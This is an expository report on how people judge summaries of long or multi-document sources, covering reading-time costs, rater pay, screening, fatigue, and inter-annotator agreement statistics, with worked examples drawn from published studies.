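# Human evaluation of summaries when raters cannot read all the sources

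## What raters judge and why reading everything fails

In human evaluation of summaries, people judge how well a short text represents a longer one. Researchers use it to compare summarization systems and to test the automatic metrics that often replace human judgment. A rater is a person who judges the summaries (studies also use "annotator", "assessor" or "participant"). The source collection is everything the summary should represent, such as fifty news articles or a single novel.

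A rater can easily evaluate a summary of one short news story by reading both and comparing them. Doing the same with fifty articles takes each rater most of a working day, so nearly every method of human evaluation for long material lets raters skip some of the reading. What they can safely skip depends on the kind of summary and the question they have to answer.

### Kinds of summary

Multi-document summarization starts from a set of documents on the same topic. *A Unified Retrieval Framework with Document Ranking and EDU Filtering* (Tan, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a summary that represents the information in the set accurately and coherently. News is the usual example. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with the output of five AI models. One of their datasets, DiverseSumm, groups articles from several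 outlets about the same event. The researchers instructed the models to report shared facts once, keep details that only some outlets had, and give both versions where articles disagreed about something important, such as the number of casualties.

A query-focused summary answers a particular question from the documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of summarization evaluations called the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) in 2001, and later rounds included query-focused tasks. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes the 2007 round, in which a NIST assessor wrote a topic and chose 25 relevant newswire articles, and each system had 250 words to answer. The slides *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2006* give a sample topic from the year before, which asked for theories about the causes and effects of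 global warming and the arguments against them. Such a question narrows what belongs in the summary but does much less to narrow what a rater has to read, because an article mostly about something else may contain the one good counterargument.

Liu and colleagues also used single long documents from CNNSum, a dataset of serialized Chinese web novels that can run past 100,000 characters. They asked for a synopsis covering the protagonist's background and aims, the main plot, at least two turning points and, if the novel was finished, the ending.

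The newest kind is the deep research report, a long document with citations that an AI system writes after searching many sources. A hospital manager might ask whether a certain air filter reduces infections on wards and receive twelve pages with eighty citations to trials, guidelines and manufacturers' websites. Nobody gave the system a fixed set of documents, so the rater doesn't have one either. The manager could open all eighty citations and still not learn that the search had missed the largest trial.

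### Faithfulness, coverage and coherence

Coherence is the easiest quality to judge because raters can assess it without reading the sources. Liu and colleagues told their raters that a coherent summary is well organized, grammatical and easy to read.

A summary is faithful if the source collection supports what it says. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, follows earlier work in defining a factual error as a statement that contradicts the source or "is not directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" by it. Some studies are more permissive. Liu and colleagues also accepted claims about widely accepted general knowledge if a credible outside reference confirmed them. This choice can change results. In a separate automatic check, human-written news summaries of scientific papers scored below the average of the five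 models when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside knowledge counted too. Liu and colleagues attribute this to human writers adding background on purpose. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense of faithfulness, with the source collection as the only evidence.

Coverage means that the summary includes what matters in the source collection. Liu and colleagues call this informativeness, and they define key information as the points that "a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential". To apply that definition directly, a rater has to know the sources well. A summary earns the top score on their five-point scale only if it omits nothing that would change a reader's understanding, and a rater who doesn't know the sources can't notice an omission, however carefully they read the summary.

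### Confirming support and ruling it out

Raters must read all the sources to judge a summary's coverage, but they can judge its coherence from the summary alone. How much they must read to judge faithfulness depends on the answer, because they can confirm a claim once they find a passage that supports it but must read every source to conclude that none does.

A claim is a short statement from the summary that a rater can judge true or false by itself. It has support if at least one passage in the sources supports it, and lacks support if none does. A rater can therefore stop after finding a supporting passage, but has to read everything to conclude that there is none. Suppose exactly one of 50 articles supports a claim, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. A rater reading in order will read (50 + 1)/2 = 25.5 articles on average to find it. For an invented claim, the rater has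 to read all 50. A good pointer, such as a correct citation, reduces the reading to one article for the supported claim but doesn't reduce it for the invented one.

This is unfortunate, since invented claims are what evaluators most want to catch. It also means that a rater who runs out of time has no neutral answer. Marking unresolved claims as unsupported will wrongly reject some true ones whose evidence was in the unread text, while accepting them will let some fabrications through. Two protocols with different defaults could therefore produce quite different error rates for the same summary.

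A rater can sometimes reject a claim quickly because one passage contradicts it. For example, the summary may say that a bridge closed in March when the only article on the closure says May. But when there are many documents, a contradiction may not show that the claim is wrong. If one article reports twelve deaths and another reports nineteen, a summary that says twelve has support, and a rater who stops at the first article won't learn that the sources disagree. In DiverseSumm, reporting such disagreements is part of the task.

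Other claims have no single supporting passage. To check "most of the articles blamed the contractor" or "none of the trials reported side effects", a rater has to count across the whole set. Liu and colleagues observe that errors are common in claims that require reasoning or synthesis, and remain hard to detect reliably. These claims also make a summary of fifty articles more useful than fifty separate summaries, so the rule that one passage is enough works best on the less interesting sentences.

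### How long the reading takes

Take a source collection of 50 articles with 2,000 words each, 100,000 words in all. At 240 words a minute one reading takes 417 minutes, or about 6.9 hours. An evaluation normally needs several topics, so that one odd topic doesn't decide the result, and several raters per topic, so that their judgments can be compared. With 30 topics and three raters each:

30 × 3 × 50 × 2,000 ÷ (240 × 60) = 625 hours

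That is nearly sixteen 40-hour weeks of reading before any judging begins. Hiring more people gets the reading done sooner but doesn't reduce the total hours, because each of the three raters on a topic has to do the reading separately. Comparing more systems adds much less work, because a rater who knows the collection can judge six summaries of it instead of one with little extra time beyond that spent on the summaries themselves.

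The figure of 240 words a minute is realistic. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, which is lower than the 300 that textbooks often repeat. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the total for the example would be between 500 and 857 hours. People reading English as a second language are slower.

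These are rates for ordinary reading, and checking is probably slower. Brysbaert cites an older proposal by the reading researcher Carver that people read at about 200 words a minute when preparing for a test, which would raise the total to 750 hours. However, Brysbaert finds no good evidence for distinct reading speeds of this kind, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. A more basic problem is that few people can remember 100,000 words after one reading, so a rater who has read everything will still have to go back and look things up.

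Searching the sources for particular words would cut the 625 hours to roughly 230, at Carver's figure of about 650 words a minute. But a good summary often uses different words from its sources. Krishna and colleagues found that only 16% of the two-word sequences in summaries of science fiction stories also occurred in the story, against 54% for abstracts of biomedical articles. A rater who searches a story for the summary's wording will often find nothing, even when the claim is true.

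Most published results come from datasets much smaller than the example. Krishna and colleagues give average lengths for eight datasets with long summaries, and the reading times below apply Brysbaert's average reading rate to those lengths.

| Source collection | Average words | One reading |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-News (sets of news articles) | 2,103 | 9 minutes |
| SQuALITY (science fiction stories) | 5,194 | 22 minutes |
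| GovReport (government reports) | 7,551 | 32 minutes |
| The 50-article example | 100,000 | 7 hours |

GovReport has the longest sources of the eight. So much of what researchers know about judging long summaries comes from material that a rater could read in half an hour, and it's unclear how well the findings apply to collections at least thirteen times as large.

### Rating form instead of content

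Because human evaluation takes so much effort, researchers often skip it. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarization published between 2018 and 2022 and found that 119 included no human evaluation of long summaries.

Another response is to keep the raters and ask them mostly about form. Vuong Tuan, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework*, built a system in which three AI components draft summaries of the same documents and a further step merges the drafts. They recruited 100 raters and sampled 20 sets of English news articles and 20 of Vietnamese ones. The raters scored anonymous summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

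- grammaticality
- non-redundancy, meaning that the summary doesn't repeat itself
- referential clarity, meaning that the reader can tell who "he" or "the company" is
- structure and coherence

The form given to raters refers to five criteria but defines only these four, and the published results include only these. None of the four concerns support or coverage, so a summary that got every fact wrong could earn full marks.

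On the English news, the new system averaged between 4.47 and 4.67 on the four criteria, while the stronger of its two rivals averaged between 3.35 and 3.67. That is good evidence that it writes cleaner prose. But Vuong Tuan and colleagues call the four criteria comprehensive and conclude that the human evaluation confirmed gains in informativeness, which nobody had rated. This is odd because reading time can't have been the obstacle. The raters had the source documents and were told to read them before scoring, and the English sets came from Multi-News, where the sources take about nine minutes to read. The protocol apparently already included this time-consuming step, and two more questions would have made use of it.

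The results of Liu and colleagues are evidence against using ratings of form as a substitute for ratings of content. Their raters scored content and form separately on 1,820 items from five datasets, with three raters per item. Human-written summaries beat every model on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. On coherence, the human summaries lost to two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The gaps are small, but a study that collected only coherence scores would have ranked those two models above the human writers.

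However, including content questions doesn't guarantee that raters read the source. Liu and colleagues showed each rater the full source beside six summaries and told them to verify every claim. They also used AI models as judges, and told only those judges to begin by reading the source carefully before evaluating any summary. The human raters may well have done this unprompted, which is a safe assumption for a news story but much less so for a novel of 100,000 characters.

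### The two choices in every protocol

Every protocol for judging summaries has to settle what unit the rater judges and what evidence the rater sees.

Raters can judge the whole summary, as in both 2026 studies above, where a rater gives the entire text one score per criterion. They can also judge smaller units, down to single claims, with the verdicts averaged into a score. To judge coverage, raters may need units from outside the summary, such as a list of facts a good summary should contain, because a missing fact can't be marked in the summary itself.

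Raters can base their judgments on the full source collection, a few selected passages, the passage a claim cites, or a summary written by someone else who read the sources. They can also rely on their own memory of a book or an AI system's argument about where to look. To judge coherence, they need only the summary itself.

What raters judge and what they read are separate choices in principle, but together they determine what a verdict can mean. A rater who judges single claims and sees only the passage cited for each reads perhaps a few hundred words per claim instead of 100,000. A verdict of "supported" still means as much as it would if the rater had read everything, but "unsupported" means only that the cited passage doesn't support the claim. The other 49 articles might. The rater can't judge coverage unless someone who knows the collection has supplied a list of what the summary should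 include.

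## The measured cost of human judging

Krishna and colleagues paid their raters $15 to $20 an hour. At those rates, the 625 hours of reading in the 50-article example would cost between $9,400 and $12,500, not including the time spent judging summaries. Published figures for real jobs are scarce, and most are plans or estimates that nobody checked by timing the work, but they give some idea of where the money goes.

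### Hours and pay

Krishna and colleagues suggested that raters scoring whole summaries of biomedical articles spend 15 minutes reading the article, five minutes on each of three summaries of it, and five minutes checking that the three scores were consistent. The total is 35 minutes per article, or just under $12 at the $20 an hour these raters charged. Reading takes 43% of that time. If the source were 100,000 words long and everything else stayed the same, reading would take about 95%, so faster scoring could save at most about 5% of the time.

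Cheaper raters may not save much. Krishna and colleagues first tried workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then hired freelancers with professional experience of writing or research. In a screening test that asked whether a story supported each claim, the Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time and the freelancers 90%, while guessing would have scored about 50%. Screening also adds to the cost. For the main claim-level study, the researchers paid nine freelancers to take the test and kept the six who scored at least 85%.

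Judging summaries of books costs much more. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, cite a study by Kim and colleagues that spent $200 to $250 and ten hours on each book, not counting the time to read it. Ou and Lapata tested their summarization methods on 194 books but checked summaries by hand for only one, because they considered it prohibitively expensive to hire several people to read books or legal documents. For that novel, 72.7% of the claims from their best method were correct, against 59.1% for the standard method they were trying to improve. Those percentages fit 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, so the difference may be only three claims.

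Judging can take a lot of time even when raters don't go back to the sources. In the 2002 round of NIST's DUC evaluations, assessors compared each summary with a reference summary written by a person who had read the articles. In *Introduction to DUC-2002*, Over and Liggett (2002) count 6,742 summaries judged and 276,697 comparisons between a sentence of a summary and a piece of a reference summary, but they don't say how many hours this took. Researchers arguing for automatic scoring estimate that an evaluation of this kind takes more than 3,000 hours.

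That is a round number with no breakdown, but the 2002 timetable allows a rough check. Teams submitted their summaries on 15 April and got their results on 7 June, about seven and a half weeks later. If the ten NIST analysts who had chosen the articles also did all the judging, and did nothing else in that time, they would have worked about 3,000 hours, or 27 minutes per summary. The estimate is therefore believable as an upper limit, but the judging alone probably took less, because 27 minutes is a long time to spend on a text of 200 words or fewer.

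NIST was already limiting human judging in 2002, when its assessors judged all 1,770 system summaries of document sets but only 3,827 of the 7,359 system summaries of single articles. Two years later it relied much more on ROUGE, a program that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with reference summaries. In *An Introduction to DUC-2004*, Over and Yen (2004) describe five tasks, three of which were scored only by ROUGE. NIST had planned to have people judge coverage in just one task, but added a second to learn more about what ROUGE scores mean. Over and Yen don't explain why NIST relied more on ROUGE, though cost is the obvious guess.

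*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of similar work outside summarization. It examines how papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes summarization, report their use of human raters. Like a rater checking a summary, each coder had to read a long document and answer set questions about it. At least two people coded each paper, and the team then settled their disagreements. Coding 41 papers by hand cost an estimated €6,300 in staff time, or about €154 a paper. The team had an AI model code another 1,603 papers, which would have cost roughly €246,000 by hand at the same rate.

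| Unit of work | Time | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biomedical article with three summaries, one rater | 35 minutes | $12 | Planned timetable and hourly rate |
| Summaries of one book | 10 hours, plus reading the book | $200–250 | Kim and colleagues, as cited by Ou and Lapata |
| A benchmark of 41 coded research papers | Not given | €6,300 | Estimate of staff costs |
| One DUC evaluation using reference summaries | Over 3,000 hours | Not given | Round estimate |

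The table is short partly because few researchers publish this information. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often leave out what raters earned. Even the 35 minutes in the first row is a target, not a measured time. Krishna and colleagues paid for actual time worked, and say most of their freelancers kept to the estimates but some ran over by half an hour to an hour.

### What researchers cut

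In the survey of 162 papers by Krishna and colleagues, 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries. Of these, 101 had none at all, and 17 used people only for short summaries. (These add up to 118, but the survey gives a total of 119 elsewhere.) Twenty papers called human evaluation of long summaries expensive, difficult or time-consuming, mainly because of the length of the texts, and 13 said that it required experts. This is good evidence that cost matters, but most of the papers made no such complaint, and some researchers may have skipped human evaluation simply because reviewers didn't ask for it.

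The other 44 papers had people judge long summaries, but most covered fewer than 50. Although 33 papers used several raters per summary, only 12 reported inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely independent raters' judgments of the same items match. Just two released the raw judgments, so later researchers often had to pay for similar work again. Krishna and colleagues wanted existing whole-summary ratings of biomedical articles to compare with their own claim-level ratings, but nobody had published any. Some of the researchers they wrote to had lost access to the data, and others cited compliance rules, so Krishna and colleagues hired three new raters.

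*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent survey of 284 papers from NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge long or open-ended generated text. Only 26 of these papers were about summarization. Among the papers that reported how many raters and items they used, the median was three raters and 170 items, and the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. About 46% of the papers reported agreement, compared with 27% of the 44 papers in the earlier survey, but this may not be an improvement because the two surveys cover such different work.

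Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures, and none used a power analysis, which is a calculation, done before a study begins, of how many items the study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Researchers on a tight budget might prefer not to do one because the required number can be large. Suppose that raters compare summaries from two systems and pick the better one each time. If they prefer the better system about 61% of the time, a study needs 170 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the study needs about 780.

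On the timetable for biomedical articles, a rater who gets a new article for each comparison needs 15 minutes to read it and ten minutes to judge two summaries. At $20 an hour, with one rater per comparison, 170 comparisons cost about $1,400 and 780 cost $6,500. With 50-article collections instead, reading alone would take more than 5,400 hours. Small differences between good systems are therefore very expensive to establish, and a study of ordinary size that finds no difference hasn't shown that the systems are equally good.

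Mei and colleagues also used AI models to sort 9,172 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 by whether they studied long generation and whether they included human evaluation. Adding up their counts by year gives these totals:

| Year | All papers | On long generation | On long generation, with human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,314 | 731 (32%) | 446 (19%) |
| 2024 | 2,810 | 871 (31%) | 573 (20%) |
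| 2025 | 4,048 | 2,018 (50%) | 872 (22%) |

The last column looks steady because the percentages are shares of all papers. The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled, but the number on long generation grew much faster, so the share of long-generation papers that included human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 and 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. AI models sorted the papers, and when people checked 356 that the models had accepted, 72 did not belong. Still, errors at a constant rate wouldn't produce such a large drop in one year.

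Mei and colleagues didn't ask authors why they had left human raters out. AI judges are probably part of the explanation, since half of the 284 hand-coded papers used them, and a fifth of those papers used them to score qualities that no person had rated. Human ratings are still needed to check whether AI judges are any good, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how papers reported human evaluation when they used it for this purpose.

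In both recent audits, the researchers ran into the problem they were studying. Mei and colleagues coded fewer papers by hand than they had planned because the work was so difficult, and they used AI models for the rest, as did Kunilovskaya and colleagues.

### Fatigue and learning

All these calculations assume that a rater's judgments are as good in the sixth hour as in the first. If tired raters make more mistakes, long sessions are inefficient, and a study may need shorter shifts or more people. In the timetable for biomedical articles, each rater had 30 summaries, or about six hours of work, though the raters may have spread it over several days. At DUC in 2002, ten assessors sharing the work equally would each have made about 27,700 comparisons.

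Krishna and colleagues found that raters judged claims much faster once they had finished the first fifth of a summary. In one experiment, the median time per claim was 116 seconds for the first five claims but 41 seconds over all of them. Krishna and colleagues attribute the speedup to raters having learned the story and being able to remember where things happened.

Because of this learning, the first few claims about a document take the longest to judge. If a summary has 20 claims, and the first five take 116 seconds each and the others 40, judging all 20 takes about 20 minutes and judging only ten takes 13. Halving the number of claims therefore saves about a third of the judging time, and none of the time the rater spent reading the source beforehand. Collecting 20 judgments about one document usually takes less time than collecting ten about each of two.

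But faster judging doesn't rule out fatigue. Raters speed up when they know the story well, but also when they get bored and stop looking things up. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure accuracy as well as speed, and to have each rater work through several documents in a session. Tiredness carries over from one document to the next, while knowledge of a particular story doesn't help with the next one. If raters judge the opening claims of their fifth story less accurately than those of their first, fatigue is a likely cause, provided that different raters read the stories in different orders so that the fifth isn't simply harder. General practice with the task would improve accuracy, though, which could hide some of the effect.

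Krishna and colleagues didn't run this comparison. In 2002, NIST had three assessors judge the same summaries for six of its document sets, but it did this to measure differences between assessors and didn't have any of them repeat their own earlier judgments. So there is direct evidence here that raters learn a document as they go, but none on whether their accuracy falls over a long session.

If it does fall, it will probably fall most for invented claims, because those need the longest searches and a tired rater is likely to cut a long search short. A good test would therefore hide known-answer checks (items whose correct verdict the researchers already know) at the start and end of the session, and many of them would be false claims.

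## How far raters agree and what agreement shows

Writing a known-answer check requires establishing the right answer, which for a large source collection can mean reading all the sources. Measuring inter-annotator agreement is easier because researchers only have to compare the raters' verdicts. High agreement is the usual evidence that a set of ratings is reliable, but it can't show that the ratings are correct.

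### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over every pair. Its main weakness is that raters often agree by chance. If two people each approve 90% of claims at random, they will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

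Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the chance agreement, which is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 claims and agree on 90. Both call 85 claims supported and 5 unsupported, and the ten disagreements split evenly, so each rater calls 90 claims supported in total:

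p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Now suppose that both raters call 45 claims supported and 45 unsupported, and disagree on ten as before. Each rater calls half of the claims supported, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Both pairs disagreed on ten claims, but those disagreements lowered kappa more for the first pair because its raters called fewer claims unsupported. In the first pair, where kappa was 0.44, at least one rater called 15 claims unsupported, and both did so for only five of them. In the second, where kappa was 0.80, at least one rater called 55 claims unsupported, and both did so for 45. Someone using these raters to find errors should worry more about the first pair, who mostly flagged different claims. Good summaries contain few errors, so a modest kappa is common when raters check them, even if percent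 agreement looks excellent.

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters and pools everyone's labels to work out the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha still works when some raters skip items, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5, which makes it useful for scores.

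Many papers describe these numbers with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, under which 0.17 is slight agreement, 0.43 is moderate and 0.85 is almost perfect. The labels describe only how closely raters agree with each other.

### Agreement depends on the question

Recent studies have measured agreement on different questions. Lv, Zhou and colleagues asked experts which of two deep research reports they preferred (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026). Han, Kim and colleagues asked experts to score such reports for quality (*DEER*, 2026). Huang, Yan and colleagues gave raters a long rubric and asked whether a report contained each point on it (*DRBench Pro*, 2026). Earlier, Koh, Ju and colleagues asked whether each sentence of a summary was consistent with the research paper or government report it came from (*How Far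 are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, 2022).

| Study | Question | Items | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Which report is better? | 5,651 pairs | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| Koh and colleagues | Is this sentence consistent with the source? | 4,190 sentences | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Huang and colleagues | Does the report contain this point? | 3,695 points | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.841 |
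| Han and colleagues | How good is this report? | 45 reports | 2 | Pearson correlation 0.81 |

Raters probably agree more as the question becomes more factual. The best evidence is a comparison within a single study, in which experts recruited by Lv and colleagues followed the same instructions on every topic. Their kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, compared with 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

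Comparing one study with another is much riskier, because the materials differ as well as the questions. Lv and colleagues discarded poor reports and kept only the best two for each question, since they wanted pairs that were hard to separate. Experts comparing a good report with a bad one would surely have agreed more. The raters in *DRBench Pro* had an easier job because they looked for one stated point in one report, and didn't need to open a source or decide whether the point was true. If the rubric contained a mistake, two raters could still agree perfectly that the report repeated it. All 3,695 judgments also came from just 12 reports, so the result could depend heavily on how clearly those reports were written.

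The sentence judgments that Koh and colleagues collected are the closest of the four to an ordinary check of faithfulness. Raters had to compare each sentence with a long document and sort any errors into seven types, which probably helps explain why they agreed less often than people looking for a known point in a report.

The statistics can also mislead, because a correlation ignores constant differences. If one expert scores every report two points lower than another, their correlation is a perfect 1 even though they never give the same score. For the experts' rankings, Han and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.74 and a pairwise agreement of 0.79, which is probably the share of report pairs that both experts put in the same order.

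Even plain percentages aren't comparable when they measure different kinds of agreement. Koh and colleagues found that 84% of verdicts matched the majority, while Lv and colleagues found that two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. When three raters choose between two options, at least two of them must be in the majority, so the share matching the majority can't fall below 67%. The experts judging pairs of reports were unanimous 57.8% of the time, so about 86% of their verdicts matched the majority. By that measure, the preferences look slightly more reliable than the factual judgments, but by kappa they look less reliable.

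Lv and colleagues also use their figure to set a practical upper limit of 71.4% on how well an AI system could predict the experts' choices. Their own system, which generates rubrics for scoring the two reports, gave the higher score to the majority's choice 65.7% of the time. They conclude that most of the remaining errors come from pairs that are truly ambiguous.

The rate at which two experts agree doesn't determine how often a perfect system could match the majority of experts. Suppose the better report is obvious to everyone in 43% of pairs, and the experts in effect choose at random in the rest. Two experts will then agree about 71% of the time, and even a perfect system can't match the majority more often than that. Now suppose every pair is equally hard, and each expert independently picks the better report 83% of the time. Two experts will again agree about 71% of the time, but a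 perfect system would match the majority about 92% of the time. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to learn why the experts disagreed.

### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes disagree because one finds the passage that supports a claim and the other stops reading before reaching it. They may also understand the same passage differently. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had people look for errors in AI summaries of short stories from Reddit. In one story, a stray terrier hears a girl say "I'll see you tomorrow" and decides that Tomorrow must be his name. The summary describes "a small terrier named Tomorrow". One group of raters called this an error because the reader knows the dog has misunderstood. Two other groups accepted the description, and both judgments seem defensible.

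Vague criteria are another cause, and "overall quality" is especially vague. In 2022, Gu and colleagues introduced MemSum, a program that summarizes a long document by selecting sentences from it, and had people compare it with an older program, NeuSum. Junker (2025), in *ReproHum #0729-04*, repeated part of this comparison for a project that tests whether other researchers can reproduce published human evaluations. For each of the 63 biomedical papers that Gu and colleagues had used, four students saw the abstract and two seven-sentence summaries, and picked the better summary.

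The four students didn't reproduce the original result. They preferred MemSum between 45% and 53% of the time, compared with 60% for Gu and colleagues' raters, and Fleiss' kappa among the students was only 0.17. Junker suggests several reasons. The instructions barely defined quality, and the papers used many medical terms that the students didn't know well. In more than half of the cases, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences. The original raters could also skip a pair if they couldn't decide, while the students had to choose every time.

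So the low kappa may partly mean that there was little difference to find. The original preference was also weak evidence, because Junker tested the published ratings and found that a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12). The published data contain only one quality judgment per pair, so nobody could have calculated agreement from them.

Raters can also understand the criteria and still have different priorities. Gu and colleagues asked about coverage and repetition separately, and found that NeuSum's summaries covered slightly more while MemSum's repeated less. Two people could read the same pair of summaries, agree on both points, and still choose differently because one minds omissions more and the other minds repetition more. Lv and colleagues tried to prevent such conflicts by telling their experts to put answering the question first, followed by usefulness, completeness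 and coherence. Such a rule should raise agreement, but it replaces the experts' priorities with the researchers', and people who use the reports may have different priorities from both groups.

The last cause is error, when a rater misreads something, forgets it or doesn't look. Researchers can often tell error from a difference in priorities by showing raters each other's reasons. A rater who missed a passage will usually concede once somebody points to it, but a rater who dislikes repetition will still dislike it. In *STORYSUMM*, three of the researchers judged every summary, and at first they all agreed on only 46% of them. They then discussed the rest until they agreed on every one. This suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights, although people also give way to colleagues to get finished.

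### Errors that one protocol finds and another misses

The stories in *STORYSUMM* averaged 767 words, or about three minutes of reading, so the raters didn't need to skip anything. Subbiah and colleagues collected 32 stories and had three AI models summarize each one, for a total of 96 summaries. Three freelancers then judged every sentence and explained any error they found. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which is surprisingly high given that all three flagged the same sentence in only 14 of the 35 summaries they marked as unfaithful. In the other 21, one of the three did not flag the sentence.

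Most researchers would accept labels with a kappa of 0.85 as correct. Subbiah and colleagues checked these labels against those from two other protocols. In one, the three researchers agreed on labels before seeing anyone else's. In the other, three new freelancers judged each summary after reading a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested.

The published percentages make it possible to work out how many summaries each protocol flagged:

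| Protocol | Of the 35 summaries the first freelancers flagged | Of the 61 they passed |
|---|---|---|
| Three researchers, after discussion | 24 | 19 |
| Three freelancers with suggestions from GPT-4 | 29 | 36 |

The researchers therefore missed 11 of the summaries that the first freelancers had flagged, and flagged 19 that the freelancers had accepted. Some of the extra flags were wrong. In one case, GPT-4 claimed that a summary had misdescribed the victim of a curse, and the raters believed it although the summary was right. But each protocol also found real errors that the others had missed. Only the first freelancers noticed that a summary kept changing the narrator's gender, and only the raters with GPT-4's suggestions noticed that another had invented a detail about a rescue team being ready to leave. Subbiah and colleagues reviewed all three sets of labels by hand and merged them.

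Agreement did not show which protocol was best. Both alternatives had much lower kappas, 0.27 for the researchers before their discussion and 0.23 for the freelancers with suggestions. Subbiah and colleagues think this is because these raters judged whole summaries. Krishna and colleagues had also found that claim-level scores vary less between raters. One missed sentence can change the verdict on a whole summary without changing the verdicts on its other sentences.

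The clearest example of a shared mistake involves a summary of a horror story about Valentine's Day. The narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, says her heart is his, and then cuts it out to eat. In the summary, he dreams of finding love. The freelancers who checked it sentence by sentence missed the error, presumably because most of them misread the same double meaning. Adding more raters of the same kind might not have helped, since they would probably have misread it too.

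It also matters who the raters are. Before choosing freelancers, Subbiah and colleagues compared four of them with four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. If a summary counts as faithful when at least three of the four raters in a group said so, the Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97% of the summaries and the freelancers 64%. The researchers themselves judged 45% faithful. (Their labels in the later comparison give 55%, so the two exercises may have differed or one number may be an error.) Raters who approve nearly everything will also have high percent agreement, which is one reason to report how often raters found errors as well as how often they agreed.

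### Selecting raters who agree

Screening out careless raters should help if they are the problem. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and approval rates of at least 99%. Each worker judged summaries of three documents on six qualities, including faithfulness and grammar. The last document came with an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 workers failed to follow. Only 26 of the 200 made no more than one mistake against the researchers' answers.

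Those 26 workers could go on to ten longer tasks. Each task had a document and four summaries, which workers scored for how well they captured the document's most important information. The 12 who finished all ten made the final list. This stage tested endurance, since workers only had to complete the tasks, whatever scores they gave. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker on the list.

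Screening raised agreement a great deal. On a new task, comparing summaries with a reference summary, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 among the eight workers who had passed screening and finished the task, and 0.08 among 276 unscreened workers.

The screened workers weren't necessarily more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared their scores on 50 questions with experts' scores and found a correlation of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show whether the workers tended to agree with the experts, disagree with them or neither. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores, so the experts weren't simply scoring at random. At best, the study shows that researchers can recruit people who agree with each other and still not know whether those people are right.

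Expertise didn't guarantee agreement either. When three researchers tried the ten longer tasks, no pair had a kappa above 0.27, while the best-matched pair of screened crowd workers reached 0.55. Anyone choosing between the groups by agreement alone would have picked the crowd workers. Importance is subjective, and the researchers may have had more developed and therefore more varied opinions about it.

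Low agreement helped expose one screened worker whose scores rarely matched anyone else's. Activity records showed that this worker submitted most scores before a person reading 130 words a minute could have finished the article. Brysbaert's average is 238 words a minute, so the worker may have read the article, but the timing is suspicious when combined with the odd scores. Removing this worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. This method works only if most of the group has read the article, because otherwise the person with the unusual scores might be the one who read it.

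### Raters who skip the same source

Raters normally skip parts of a large source collection, and they may well skip the same parts. Suppose a summary of 50 articles contains 100 claims. Ten are invented, and each of the other 90 is supported by exactly one article, with the support spread evenly across the collection. Two raters each have time to read ten articles, and they mark a claim as unsupported if they don't find support for it.

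If both raters read only the first ten articles, both find support for the same 18 claims and reject the other 82. They agree on every claim, so kappa is 1. But 72 of the 82 rejected claims have support in articles neither rater opened, so only 28 of each rater's 100 verdicts are correct.

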